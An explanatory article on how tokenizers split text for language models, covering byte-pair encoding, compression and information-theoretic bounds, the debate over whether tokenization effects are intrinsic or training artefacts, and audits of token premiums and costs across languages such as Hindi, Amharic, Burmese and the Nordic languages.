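# Whether tokenization changes meaning, reasoning and multilingual efficiency in language models

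## How text is cut into tokens, and what an "intrinsic" effect would be

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and predicts what comes next. Before the model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, a step called tokenization. Tokens are pieces of text, often a word or part of one, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The tokenizer also joins tokens back into text. Developers build the vocabulary before training the model, mostly by counting which strings are common in a large sample of text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen existing tokenizers, with vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

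A tokenizer's vocabulary reflects the text used to build it, so tokenizers work unequally across languages and often split words at points that don't match grammatical boundaries. Splitting text into more tokens requires more computation. Researchers disagree about whether the splits also change how a model interprets words and how well it reasons, and whether any such changes would remain if developers trained the model differently.

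### From characters to vectors

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Nearly all text on the web uses UTF-8, an encoding that spends between one and four bytes on each character. A basic Latin letter takes one byte. Cyrillic and Arabic letters take two, and Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Ethiopic (the script of Amharic) and most Chinese characters take three. The word for "water" shows what this does, counting the Hindi vowel signs as characters:

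| Language | Word | Characters | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | water | 5 | 5 |
| Russian | вода | 4 | 8 |
| Arabic | ماء | 3 | 6 |
| Hindi | पानी | 4 | 12 |
| Amharic | ውሃ | 2 | 6 |
| Chinese | 水 | 1 | 3 |

Each Chinese character takes three bytes, but the Chinese word is only one character long, so it is the shortest in bytes. The Hindi word also takes three bytes per character, and it has about as many characters as the English word.

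Before using their vocabulary, most tokenizers pretokenize the text, which means splitting it by rules, usually at spaces. No token can cross a split, so a tokenizer that splits at spaces can never make "New York" a single token, however common it is. The rules differ between tokenizers in ways that look trivial. As Altıntaş and colleagues point out, GPT-2's tokenizer always separates "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the tokenizer of BLOOM, a multilingual model, does not. GPT-4's rules group digits in threes from the left, which turns 1337 into 133 and 7, while other models split every number into single digits.

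The tokenizer then cuts each stretch of text into pieces from its vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number in that vocabulary. The model uses the number to look up a vector, a long row of values set during training, in a table. This vector is all that the model receives about the token. The number doesn't encode spelling, so two tokens that look alike are related only through what training has put into their vectors. If a tokenizer cuts "dogs" into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog", but if "dogs" is a single token, the model has to learn the connection from the training text.

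### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the most common way to build a vocabulary. It began as a data-compression method, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems at the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not translate or produce words outside it. A BPE vocabulary contains both whole words and parts of words, so a rare word can be split into pieces that are in the vocabulary.

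The procedure starts with single characters or, in most current tokenizers, single bytes. It counts every adjacent pair of pieces in a corpus, joins the most frequent pair into a new piece wherever it occurs, adds that piece to the vocabulary, and counts again. The only setting is the number of merges. For example, a corpus of twelve words might contain *sing* four times, *ring*, *king* and *song* twice each, and *wing* and *sang* once each. Its nine different letters are the starting tokens.

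| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New piece | *sing*, *king*, *song* afterwards | Tokens in corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | | s·i·n·g, k·i·n·g, s·o·n·g | 48 |
| 1 | n + g | 12 | ng | s·i·ng, k·i·ng, s·o·ng | 36 |
| 2 | i + ng | 9 | ing | s·ing, k·ing, s·o·ng | 27 |
| 3 | s + ing | 4 | sing | sing, k·ing, s·o·ng | 23 |

The vocabulary now has twelve entries: nine letters plus *ng*, *ing* and *sing*. To cut a word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. *King*, which was in the corpus, becomes k·i·ng after the first merge and k·ing after the second, and the third does not apply. *Singing*, which was not in the corpus, becomes s·i·ng·i·ng, then s·ing·ing, then sing·ing.

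That last cut falls between the stem and the ending, but the algorithm counts letters and doesn't use grammar. It gives the *ing* in *king* the same token, and so the same vector, as the ending of *singing*. The experiments on word meaning test, in large part, whether shared tokens like this mislead a trained model.

*Singer* is a different problem, because the corpus contained no *e*. Many tokenizers avoid this problem by keeping all 256 byte values in the vocabulary, so any character can be split into its bytes if necessary. But the BPE trainer in *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, starts only from the byte values that occur in its sample, and three of the suite's tokenizers ended up unable to represent some bytes.

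Unigram tokenizers, the main alternative to BPE, start with a large set of candidate pieces and discard the ones whose removal least reduces the probability of the training text. They split a new string into the most probable sequence of the remaining pieces, whereas BPE replays its merges.

### The measures

The toy vocabulary allows four ways of writing *sing*: sing, s·ing, s·i·ng and s·i·n·g. All four decode to the same string, but the tokenizer only ever returns the first, called the canonical segmentation, which is nearly always the only one a model is trained on. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). Retokenization means giving a trained model one of these alternatives, such as s·ing for sing. It is a useful experiment because it changes the tokens while keeping the text identical.

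Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. In the toy corpus it starts at 48/12 = 4 and falls to 23/12, or about 1.9, after three merges. Its minimum is 1, when every word in the text has its own entry in the vocabulary. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, decline to use fertility across languages because they say there is no agreed definition of a word. Chinese does not put spaces between words, and Eastern Canadian Inuktitut has a single word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". *Beyond Fertility* (2025) points out that fertility also cannot distinguish splits that the language requires from splits caused by a badly allocated vocabulary.

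Token premium avoids words altogether. It is the number of tokens a text needs in one language, divided by the number its translation needs in a reference language, usually English. Byte premium is the same ratio in UTF-8 bytes. Suppose an English passage takes 1,000 bytes and its Hindi translation 2,400. The byte premium of Hindi is 2.4, whatever the tokenizer. Tokenizer A cuts the English into 250 tokens and the Hindi into 1,200, a token premium of 4.8. Tokenizer B, whose vocabulary has more and longer Hindi pieces, also needs 250 tokens for the English but only 400 for the Hindi, a token premium of 1.6. The two ratios are connected:

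token premium = byte premium × (bytes per token in English ÷ bytes per token in Hindi)

For A that is 2.4 × 4/2, and for B it is 2.4 × 4/6. A byte-level model, which reads raw bytes and has no learned vocabulary, uses one token per byte in every language, so its token premium equals the byte premium. Removing the subword vocabulary therefore leaves the inequality in place.

The byte premium combines how many bytes a script uses per character, relative to English, with how many characters the language needs to express the same content (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024). Their paper, *A Bit of a Problem*, reports a premium of 5.10 for Burmese on one large translation corpus, while the 2025 paper on tokenizer inequities quotes 3.51 from earlier work. The size of a premium therefore depends on the parallel text used to calculate it, though values from the three larger corpora in the 2024 study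 correlate at above 0.9.

Bits per byte (BPB) is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the token that actually came next a probability of one in eight, it pays three bits for that token; a better prediction costs less. BPB adds up the bits and divides by the bytes of the original text, which comes to

BPB = tokens per byte × bits per token

Suppose one model cuts a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and needs 3.2 bits for each, and another cuts it into 200 tokens and needs 4 bits for each. Both use 800 bits, or 0.8 bits per byte, so they predict the text equally well. Yet the second model's error per token is 25% higher.

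Bits per byte (BPB) is not fully independent of the tokenizer, though many papers describe it that way. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. A larger vocabulary raises the bits per token and lowers the tokens per byte, and the two changes do not cancel. The best-scoring vocabulary had about 24,000 entries on English web text, 504 on Hindi and about 117,000 on Russian. They also prove that no measure can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true distribution scores best, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie. BPB lacks the third. It still shows which pairing of model and tokenizer compresses a text better, but some of a gap between two vocabularies may come from the tokenizer and not from what the models learned.

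BPB is also not directly comparable across languages, since a byte of Chinese and a byte of English carry different amounts of content. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers and found that changing the tokenizer moved every language's BPB more than changing the random seed did. Language still accounted for 99.4% of all the variation, so the effect of the tokenizer is visible only in comparisons within one language.

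### Three readings of "the tokenizer did it"

Suppose a model fails at some task and someone blames the tokenizer. The charge can mean three quite different things.

An "intrinsic" effect can mean one common to all subword tokenizers, whose vocabularies mix whole words, word parts and single characters or bytes. Suppose ten laboratories each build a vocabulary from their own corpus, and "banana" is a single token in all of them. All ten models miscount its letters, however long they train, because they never receive the letters. A model that reads bytes would help, but another subword vocabulary would not.

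The effect may instead be specific to one vocabulary. For example, a hospital's model might summarise patients' letters well in every language but Amharic. The sample used to build its vocabulary contained no Amharic, so the tokenizer splits each character into three byte tokens, and long letters exceed the model's context window. Further training can't reduce the number of tokens, but a new vocabulary built from a sample that includes Amharic can. Real vocabularies have similar gaps. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that a token covers 4.22 bytes of Burmese on average with the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a Chinese model, and 1.47 bytes with two other tokenizers that have no pieces for the script.

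The effect may instead depend on how the model was trained with that vocabulary. Suppose two models use the same tokenizer, with the toy vocabulary above, so that *king* is k·ing in both. One is trained on a shelf of children's books and continues "the king" as though it were an activity, like singing. The other is trained on a thousand times as much text, in which *k* is followed by *ing* in every kind of sentence, and doesn't make this mistake.

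An intrinsic effect here is one that follows from the tokenizer and remains however the model is trained. The banana and Amharic cases are both intrinsic, though the Amharic one is easy to remedy. The *king* case is a training artefact, because the effect shrinks or disappears when the data, scale or method of training changes but the tokenizer stays the same.

Few experiments can, on their own, separate an intrinsic effect of tokenization from one that depends on training. Comparing models that share architecture, data and budget and differ only in their tokenizer can show that the tokenizer makes a difference under one training recipe, but not that the difference would last under a bigger one. Testing that requires keeping the vocabulary fixed and varying the training. Commercial models differ in both tokenizer and training, so a comparison between two of them cannot show which caused a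 difference in results.

The line between tokenizer and training is also blurrier than the definitions suggest, because the tokenizer decides what the model has to predict at each step. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, give the example of 347 + 231. If 578 is one token, the model chooses once among a thousand options and gets no partial credit for two correct digits. If it is three tokens, the model chooses among ten options three times and is corrected on each choice. Small models trained on such sums learned quickly and reliably when answers were split into single digits, but unreliably when answers were whole numbers, largely regardless of the form of the inputs. Still, the five best checkpoints averaged 98.9% correct with digits in and whole numbers out, against 85.3% with whole numbers on both sides. The tokenizer makes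 the skill harder to learn here but not unreachable, so by the definition above the effect counts as a training artefact, even though the tokenizer causes it.

### Two broad views

Some researchers argue that the tokenizer itself limits models. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, argue that developers reuse old tokenizers with little justification, which fragments meaningful units in specialised text and in languages with rich word formation. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, make the strongest version of this claim. They asked open models to replace marked words in news articles and found cases where the model returned the same word in different tokens, as if it had made a change. They conclude that the tokenizer layer causes the problem and that larger models don't systematically fix it. Their evidence about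 size comes from comparing models within families, where larger models were not reliably better. They did not vary the training of any model, so the experiment cannot exclude the *king* explanation.

Altıntaş and colleagues have stronger evidence for a similar conclusion. They trained models that were identical except for the tokenizer, and found that differences in how well the models handled typos and odd formatting persisted across model scales. Some who hold this view favour abolishing the fixed vocabulary. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) proposes a model that learns its own segments. It calls tokenization a "handcrafted preprocessing step", but concedes that no earlier tokenizer-free model had matched tokenizer-based ones with the same amount of compute.

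The other camp holds that models mostly learn to work around their tokenizers, and that data and training explain the rest. Zheng and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions kept most of their accuracy on text split into tokens in ways they had never seen, and concluded that models are "less tied to their tokenizer than previously believed". The models lacked this ability before instruction training and had it afterwards, with the same tokenizer, so it is a clear example of an effect that depends on training. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) compared 159 models and found no tokenizer metric, meaning a score computed from the tokenizer without training a model, that consistently predicted performance. This support is indirect and limited, since a tokenizer could matter a great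 deal through some property that nobody has yet thought to measure.

Alqahtani and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, respond to studies that find only small differences between tokenizers. They argue that over 90% of common words are single tokens in any case, so the tokenizers being compared barely differ on most of the input. If they are right, a null result on ordinary English is weak evidence about Turkish or Amharic, where far more words are split into pieces. It would also partly support the second camp, since the choice of tokenizer would make little difference for much of everyday English.

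## What theory says a tokenizer can and cannot take away

Most tokenizers are lossless, meaning that decoding a text's tokens gives back the same bytes. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) writes this condition as ρ(τ(s)) = s for every string s, where τ is the tokenizer and ρ the decoder. Two different texts then never share a token sequence, so each sequence has the same probability as its text, and the entropy of the source, its average information in bits, stays the same. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Byte Language Models* that a finer tokenizer only spreads the same information over more tokens.

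In *The Foundations of Tokenization*, Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024) call a learning method consistent if its estimates approach the true probability of every text as the data grows. They prove that a consistent method trained on tokens also learns the right probabilities for text, provided that tokenizing and then decoding leaves the true distribution unchanged. A lossless tokenizer always meets that condition. With unlimited data and a model able to fit it, training on a vocabulary of 1,000 entries, one of 200,000 or raw bytes would therefore produce the same probabilities for text. Real training falls far short of those conditions, so a lossless tokenizer can do harm only by making something harder to learn from finite data or by changing how much computation the model does on each piece of text.

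The theorem does not rule out the trouble with *banana*. Recovering the letters requires the vocabulary list, which the model never gets, so it has to learn the spelling from training texts that spell the word out. This makes the spelling harder to learn, but it is a less serious obstacle than a tokenizer that deletes letters.

Some tokenizers delete information. Gastaldi and colleagues list the usual causes, which are steps that normalise text before splitting it: lowercasing, stripping accents, removing punctuation and making all whitespace alike. After lowercasing, "US" and "us" are the same tokens. If two texts each have a true probability of 0.4 and the tokenizer merges them, the model learns 0.8 for the merged sequence, and a deterministic decoder assigns all of it to one text. A catch-all token for unknown strings has the same effect. In an example from *Tokenization and the Noiseless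 Channel* (Zouhar, Meister and colleagues, 2023), "two cows" and "two birds" both become "two", a space and the unknown token. Training cannot undo such a merger, so it is intrinsic in the strictest sense. BPE over bytes avoids it as long as the vocabulary keeps all 256 byte values.

### One text, many token sequences

Just as *sing* could be cut in four ways, most texts have several possible token sequences. A model that writes tokens can arrive at a text by any of them, so the probability it gives the text is a sum:

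P(text) = sum of P(sequence) over all token sequences that spell the text

For example, three token sequences from the previous section's toy vocabulary spell the string *ing*. The probabilities below are invented, and the text ends after the *g* in each case.

| Sequence | Step by step | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ing | 0.05 | 0.0500 |
| i·ng | 0.10 × 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| i·n·g | 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 | 0.0005 |
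| all three | | 0.0525 |

The canonical segmentation has 95% of the total probability. Scoring the text by that segmentation alone, which is the usual practice, gives 4.32 bits, whereas summing over all segmentations gives the model's actual figure of 4.25 bits.

A perfectly trained model would assign zero probability to the lower two rows, since its training text never contained them. Gastaldi and colleagues call the probability that real models still assign to them "spurious" ambiguity. It arises because training is finite and because softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero. More training can shrink it, so it counts as a training artefact.

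How large is it in practice? Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, count 78 ways for GPT-2 to spell "Hello, world", with nearly all the probability on the canonical one. Over longer texts the leaks matter more. They approximated the full sum for four open models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text, and every model needed significantly fewer bits per byte than its canonical score suggested. Published BPB figures that use only the canonical segmentation are therefore somewhat too high. (Whether a trained model *reads* unusual segmentations as well as the canonical one is a separate, experimental matter.)

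### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

Vieira and colleagues use the sum to explain why a space at the end of a prompt can spoil a model's output, a fault that puzzles users. Given the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 assigns "one" a probability of 0.98 and goes on to write "-eyed man is king". With a space at the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" drops to 0.0000005 and the model writes "ills of the world" instead.

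GPT-2's vocabulary attaches a space to the front of the word after it. Its training data contained the single token " one" many times, and a lone space followed by "one" almost never. A trailing space in the prompt forces that rare form. The same problem occurs with the toy vocabulary, which splits the prompt *si* into s·i. Every *sing* in the corpus was one token, so *ng* never followed s·i in training, and the model gives *ng* a low probability there even though *sing* was the most common word in the corpus.

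The right calculation works with characters:

P(next character | prompt) = P(texts that begin with prompt + character) ÷ P(texts that begin with prompt)

Each probability on the right is again a sum over token sequences, and now the last token may run past the end of the prompt. For "Hello, worl" there are 36,608 such sequences, and GPT-2 puts 98% of the weight on the one with the whole token " world". The ordinary procedure leaves out that sequence because it cuts the prompt into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l", and the model then writes "worlwide".

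A popular fix, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model generate it again, requiring the new token to begin with the removed characters. This works for the proverb but not for "Hello, worl", because the likeliest token beginning with "l" after " wor" is still "l", so removing one token is not enough. Vieira and colleagues instead keep several of the most probable sequences at each character. Their error levels off once they keep about eight, though the method is somewhat slower. It changes neither the tokenizer nor the model's weights, so the model could already finish the word, and the fault lay in how the software presented the prompt.

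### How short a token sequence can be

Losslessness also sets a floor on length. With V entries in the vocabulary, log₂ V bits are enough to number any token, so n tokens take n × log₂ V bits to write down. Shannon's source coding theorem, the result on which Zouhar and colleagues build, rules out any lossless code that uses fewer bits on average than the information I in the text. Hence n × log₂ V ≥ I, or

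tokens needed ≥ information in bits ÷ log₂(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, a token can carry at most 17.6 bits, so a text with 100 bits of information needs at least 100 ÷ 17.6 = 5.7 tokens. This bound holds on average over many texts, not for every text. A vocabulary could include one particular 100-bit sentence as a single entry, but that would leave one fewer entry for other texts.

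*Know Your Limits* (2025) quotes 0.85 bits per byte for transformer-based compression of Wikipedia. At that rate, 100 bits encode about 118 bytes, or some twenty English words. At four bytes per token, which Wang and colleagues give as typical, that is 29 tokens, five times the minimum. The minimum assumes that each token carries its full 17.6 bits, which requires every vocabulary entry to be equally likely at every point, regardless of the preceding text. In real language, some tokens are much more likely than others. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* by Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026), the tokens of a 16,000-entry English BPE vocabulary averaged about 10.5 bits out of a possible 14 when measured without context. Context makes tokens more predictable still, so the 29 tokens above carry 3.4 bits each.

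Trying to close the gap completely would be a mistake. Erdogan and colleagues cite earlier work on arithmetic coding, which compresses text almost to its limit, and report that models trained on the output can do much worse. Perfectly compressed text looks like random digits, with none of the regularities a model learns from. A bigger vocabulary also barely changes the floor, because doubling it adds only one bit per token.

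### The gaps between languages

When a text and its translation share a tokenizer, the vocabulary size is the same for both and cancels out. The floor therefore requires a token premium equal to the ratio of the two texts' information, and that ratio seems to be close to 1.

Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, trained separate models on the same verses from 106 Bibles in 62 languages and measured how many bits each model needed for verses held out of training. The difficulty of the Bibles had a standard deviation of 0.076 on a logarithmic scale, or about 8%. A language two standard deviations harder than English would need 116 bits for a text that takes 100 bits in English, and at least 6.6 tokens where English needs 5.7. This may overstate the real differences, since some of the extra bits reflect the weakness of the 2019 models.

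*Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages from a parallel corpus. Bits per translated sentence did not correlate significantly with the sentence's length in characters, bytes or tokens, though a test with only ten languages could have missed a modest correlation. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that differences in bits between languages shrink substantially once researchers control for encoding and tokenization.

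Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, raise a reasonable objection to all these comparisons. A translation keeps the meaning, but bits measure how predictable the wording is, so one German version of an English sentence may take more bits than the original and another fewer. According to *Apples to Apples?*, this noise averages out after about 500 sentences, though languages may differ somewhat in how densely they pack information. The noise is also small next to the premiums in question. Mielke and colleagues found a standard deviation of roughly 5% among eleven German Bibles.

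Actual premiums are much larger. In a byte-level model, Burmese has the premium of 5.10 mentioned earlier. With subword tokenizers, the premium depends heavily on the tokenizer. Erdogan and colleagues found that most of OpenAI's tokenizers produced several times more tokens per character for Hindi, Japanese and Chinese than a multilingual tokenizer did, while the newest they tested, o200k_base, came much closer to it. The tokenizers encoded the same text, with the same information, so only their vocabularies can explain the difference.

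A byte can carry up to 8 bits, so 100 bits need at least 12.5 byte tokens, only 2.2 times the minimum for a large vocabulary. Burmese needs far more because its bytes are predictable. Each letter takes three bytes, the first of which is always the same and the second of which has only three possible values, so two of every three tokens carry almost no information.

### What the extra tokens cost, and what they may buy

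Providers charge by the token, usually at different rates for input and output, so a bill grows in proportion to the token count:

price = input tokens × input rate + output tokens × output rate

If a language has a token premium of 3, the same content costs three times as much, and a context window holds a third as much text.

The computation can grow faster. Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to relate each token to the tokens before it. In full attention every token looks at itself and all its predecessors, which gives

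pairs = n(n + 1) ÷ 2 ≈ n² ÷ 2

for n tokens. An English document of 1,000 tokens makes about half a million pairs. Its translation at 3,000 tokens makes 4.5 million, nine times as many. The rest of the work in a transformer grows in proportion to n, so the total rises by a factor between three and nine, nearer nine for long documents. Many recent designs soften this. In the models that Wang and colleagues trained, three layers out of four use a cheaper mechanism whose work grows only linearly.

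That extra work can still be useful. Every token passes through all the layers, so a text split into more tokens gets more processing from the same number of parameters. Wang and colleagues tested whether this helps by training families of byte-level and subword transformers at many sizes. The byte models predicted text better at equal parameter counts, but the subword models always did better at equal training compute. The researchers then ran subword models through their layers four times, which adds computation without adding tokens, and this closed most of the gap in bits per byte at equal parameter counts. So most of the byte models' advantage seems to have come from the extra computation. The comparison slightly favours bytes, because the byte models used two training aids that the subword models did not. Both kinds of model improved when the researchers tried the aids on them, but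 the byte models improved more.

This is little comfort to a Burmese user. The experiment compared whole models, not languages within one model, so it can't show that a language with a high premium gets better answers in return. Most of the extra steps also go to predictions that were already easy. Wang and colleagues found that many byte positions were very easy to predict and that the difficulty was concentrated near the boundaries of word-like chunks.

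### Which vocabularies are easy to learn from

That leaves learning from finite data. Zouhar and colleagues propose a tokenizer metric for it. They treat the tokenizer as a code for sending text down a noiseless channel, meaning one that never garbles anything, and ask how much of the channel's capacity the tokens use:

efficiency = entropy of the token frequencies ÷ log₂(vocabulary size)

In their example, a vocabulary of six tokens has an entropy of 2.50 bits out of a possible 2.58, an efficiency of 0.97. Adding six very rare tokens raises the entropy to 3.08 bits but lowers the efficiency to 0.86. The intuition is that a rare token appears too seldom for a model to learn a good vector for it, while an extremely common one appears in so many settings that it has little distinct meaning.

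Ordinary entropy doesn't let one choose how heavily to penalise each kind of imbalance, so they replace it with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable setting α:

H_α = log₂(sum of pᵅ over all tokens) ÷ (1 − α)

Here p is a token's share of the text. As α approaches 1 this becomes ordinary entropy, and larger values of α give more weight to the most frequent tokens. Four tokens with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an efficiency of 0.875 under ordinary entropy and 0.73 at α = 2.5. Four equally common tokens have an efficiency of 1 in both cases.

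That value of α came from a search for the best fit, on half of the data, to the quality of translation systems between German and English. With it, efficiency had a correlation of 0.78 with translation quality, compared with 0.56 for ordinary efficiency and −0.32 for the length of the token sequence. The high α suggests that the worst vocabularies were those with too many very frequent tokens, which is not what someone worried about rare words would expect.

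The theory's score counts tokens one at a time, so shuffling every token in a corpus would destroy the text without changing the score. Two tokens that always occur together still count as two separate pieces of information. *TokEval* addresses this with a measure of the entropy of each token given the one before it. The score also does not depend on how many tokens a text takes, so it does not measure how much computation the text requires. A vocabulary can look well balanced over a whole corpus but serve one of its languages badly. In deriving the formula, Zouhar and colleagues set to zero a term for the link between a text's length and the cost of its tokens, which they found to be small and negative in preliminary measurements.

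Their evidence is also narrow, since they tested only translation, on one million sentence pairs from one pair of languages. When they compared BPE with four other tokenization methods, the choice of method still helped predict quality after they accounted for efficiency, so the efficiency score does not capture everything that makes a vocabulary good. Lopardo and colleagues' negative result on tokenizer metrics is another reason for caution.

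## Token counts and cost across languages in deployed models

In September 2026 CLEAR, a research consortium that studies how evenly AI serves speakers of different languages, published token counts for about 200 languages. One sentence in the study takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic, or two and six times as many as in English. In one model the language with the highest count took 17 times as many tokens as the one with the lowest, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Even among the twenty most common languages on the internet, the highest count was 1.5 to 5 times the lowest.

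### How auditors count

Measuring token premiums requires the same text in many languages. Most audits use FLORES-200, about 2,000 sentences from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks, professionally translated into about 200 languages. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages.

Counting tokens is easy when the developer publishes the tokenizer, but Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenizers for Claude and Gemini. For those models, an auditor sends the text through the paid API and reads the billed token count. That count includes a few tokens that the provider adds to every prompt, which can distort the result for a single short sentence. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, therefore joined sentences into blocks of about 6,000 characters. For three models, he counted Ukrainian news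 text with both the published tokenizer and the billing method, and the two counts differed by at most 1.8%.

A tokenizer can have a low token premium, the ratio of a language's token count to that of English, partly because it encodes English inefficiently. Sarvam-1, a model by the Indian company Sarvam AI, has a premium of only 1.07 for Marathi, but its tokenizer also needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's does. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) point out in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* that dividing Sarvam-1's Marathi count by GPT-4o's English count instead gives 1.25.

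A tokenizer that replaces a whole Amharic word with a single catch-all token for unknown strings gets a misleadingly low count. Camara had to correct for this.

### The first audits

Petrov and colleagues found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) that the tokenizer behind ChatGPT and GPT-4 used about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian and up to 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

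Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, reported a lower maximum token premium of about 5 times, for languages such as Telugu and Georgian, partly because they averaged over scripts and covered fewer languages. They also ran real tasks through OpenAI's API, where summarising news articles in Telugu or Amharic cost up to four times as much as in English, counting both prompts and summaries. That is slightly less than the raw token premium for Telugu, probably in part because the instructions were in English for every article.

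ChatGPT could then handle only 4,096 tokens at once, which left no room in the prompt for even one worked example of the task for most of the Telugu and Amharic articles. Worked examples improved ChatGPT's results in most of the languages where they fitted, so Ahia and colleagues suspected that Telugu speakers were getting worse results as well as paying more. They could not test this because the prompts with examples did not fit. Examples did not help BLOOMZ, the other model in the study, in any language, so the loss would not apply to every model.

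### European languages

Ovcharov measured tokens per word for six tokenizers in 25 European languages, using SIB-200, a set of parallel texts built from FLORES sentences. Averaged across the tokenizers, English took 1.23 tokens per word, Spanish 1.46, German 1.76, Polish 2.25, Finnish 2.99, and Greek and Maltese about 3.1. Ukrainian took 2.66, which is 15 to 18% more than related languages such as Polish and Czech. Counts also differed widely between tokenizers. Greek took 2.29 tokens per word with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tokenizer and 5.73 with Alibaba's Qwen3 tokenizer.

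These figures exaggerate what some speakers pay. Translations of the same text differ in how many words they use, although Ovcharov attributes any difference on parallel text to the tokenizer alone. Finnish *talossani* means "in my house". If the tokenizer cuts it into *talo*, *ssa* and *ni*, and each English word is one token, Finnish has three times as many tokens per word, yet both versions take three tokens and cost the same. Ovcharov's Finnish figure is 2.4 times the English one, but audits that count tokens in whole texts find a smaller ratio.

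One of these is by Niklas Silfverström, a co-founder of the company Klang. Silfverström (2026), in *The Nordic token tax*, sent about 3,000 sentences from FLORES and a set of news translations through twelve of the newest models from nine companies, and counted the tokens on the bill. On the FLORES sentences, with one flagship model per company as of 1 November 2026, the results were:

| Language | Lowest premium | Highest premium | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
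|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 1.32 | 1.68 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| Norwegian | 1.35 | 1.66 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| Danish | 1.38 | 1.73 | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| Finnish | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.75 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had all the highest figures. The cheapest model for Swedish was not the cheapest for Finnish, so a company that serves both countries would have to count tokens in each language. Premiums were slightly lower for news text.

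Silfverström also found that the Swedish and Norwegian translations are within 0.2% of the English in character count, while the Finnish is 6% longer. The byte premium of Swedish must be close to 1, since only *å*, *ä*, *ö* and a few rarer letters take more than one byte. Nearly all of the Swedish token premium therefore comes from vocabularies with too few long Swedish pieces. In GPT-6.1's vocabulary, *meeting* is one token, while its Swedish equivalent *mötet* is two, *mö* and *tet*. Viking, an open model from 2024 built for Nordic languages, needs only about 5% more tokens for Swedish than for English, but that figure uses Viking's own English count and may make the model look more efficient than it is, as with Marathi and Sarvam-1.

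Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, costs 41% extra for Swedish. Mistral's vocabulary has about 50% more entries than OpenAI's with letters such as *é* and *ç*, but about the same number with *å*, *ä* or *ö*.

### Scripts and the Latin alphabet

Languages from outside Europe need even more tokens relative to English, and the ratio varies more among them. Arimbur and colleagues ran nine public tokenizers on the 25 combinations of Indian language and script in FLORES. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Hindi had the lowest ratio, at 1.57 times as many tokens as English. Odia needed 5.01 times as many, and Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, needed 13.72 times as many. An average sentence takes 26 tokens in English and about 358 in Santali.

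African languages show a similar spread. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports a premium above 1 for every African language it covers, with all eleven tokenizers. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median premium was 1.88, while Amharic reached 7.4 and N'Ko, a script for the Manding languages of West Africa, reached 8.9. On the Universal Declaration, Camara found that the premium for Amharic fell from 10 in older tokenizers to 6.8 in the newest commercial tokenizer in a set of seven released in 2023 and 2024.

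A Latin script usually helps. CLEAR found that Asturian, a language of northern Spain, did well because of its alphabet and its similarity to languages like Italian, even though it has few speakers and no text of its own in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. But Mizo, a language of north-east India also written in Latin letters, takes 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English in every tokenizer that Arimbur and colleagues tried.

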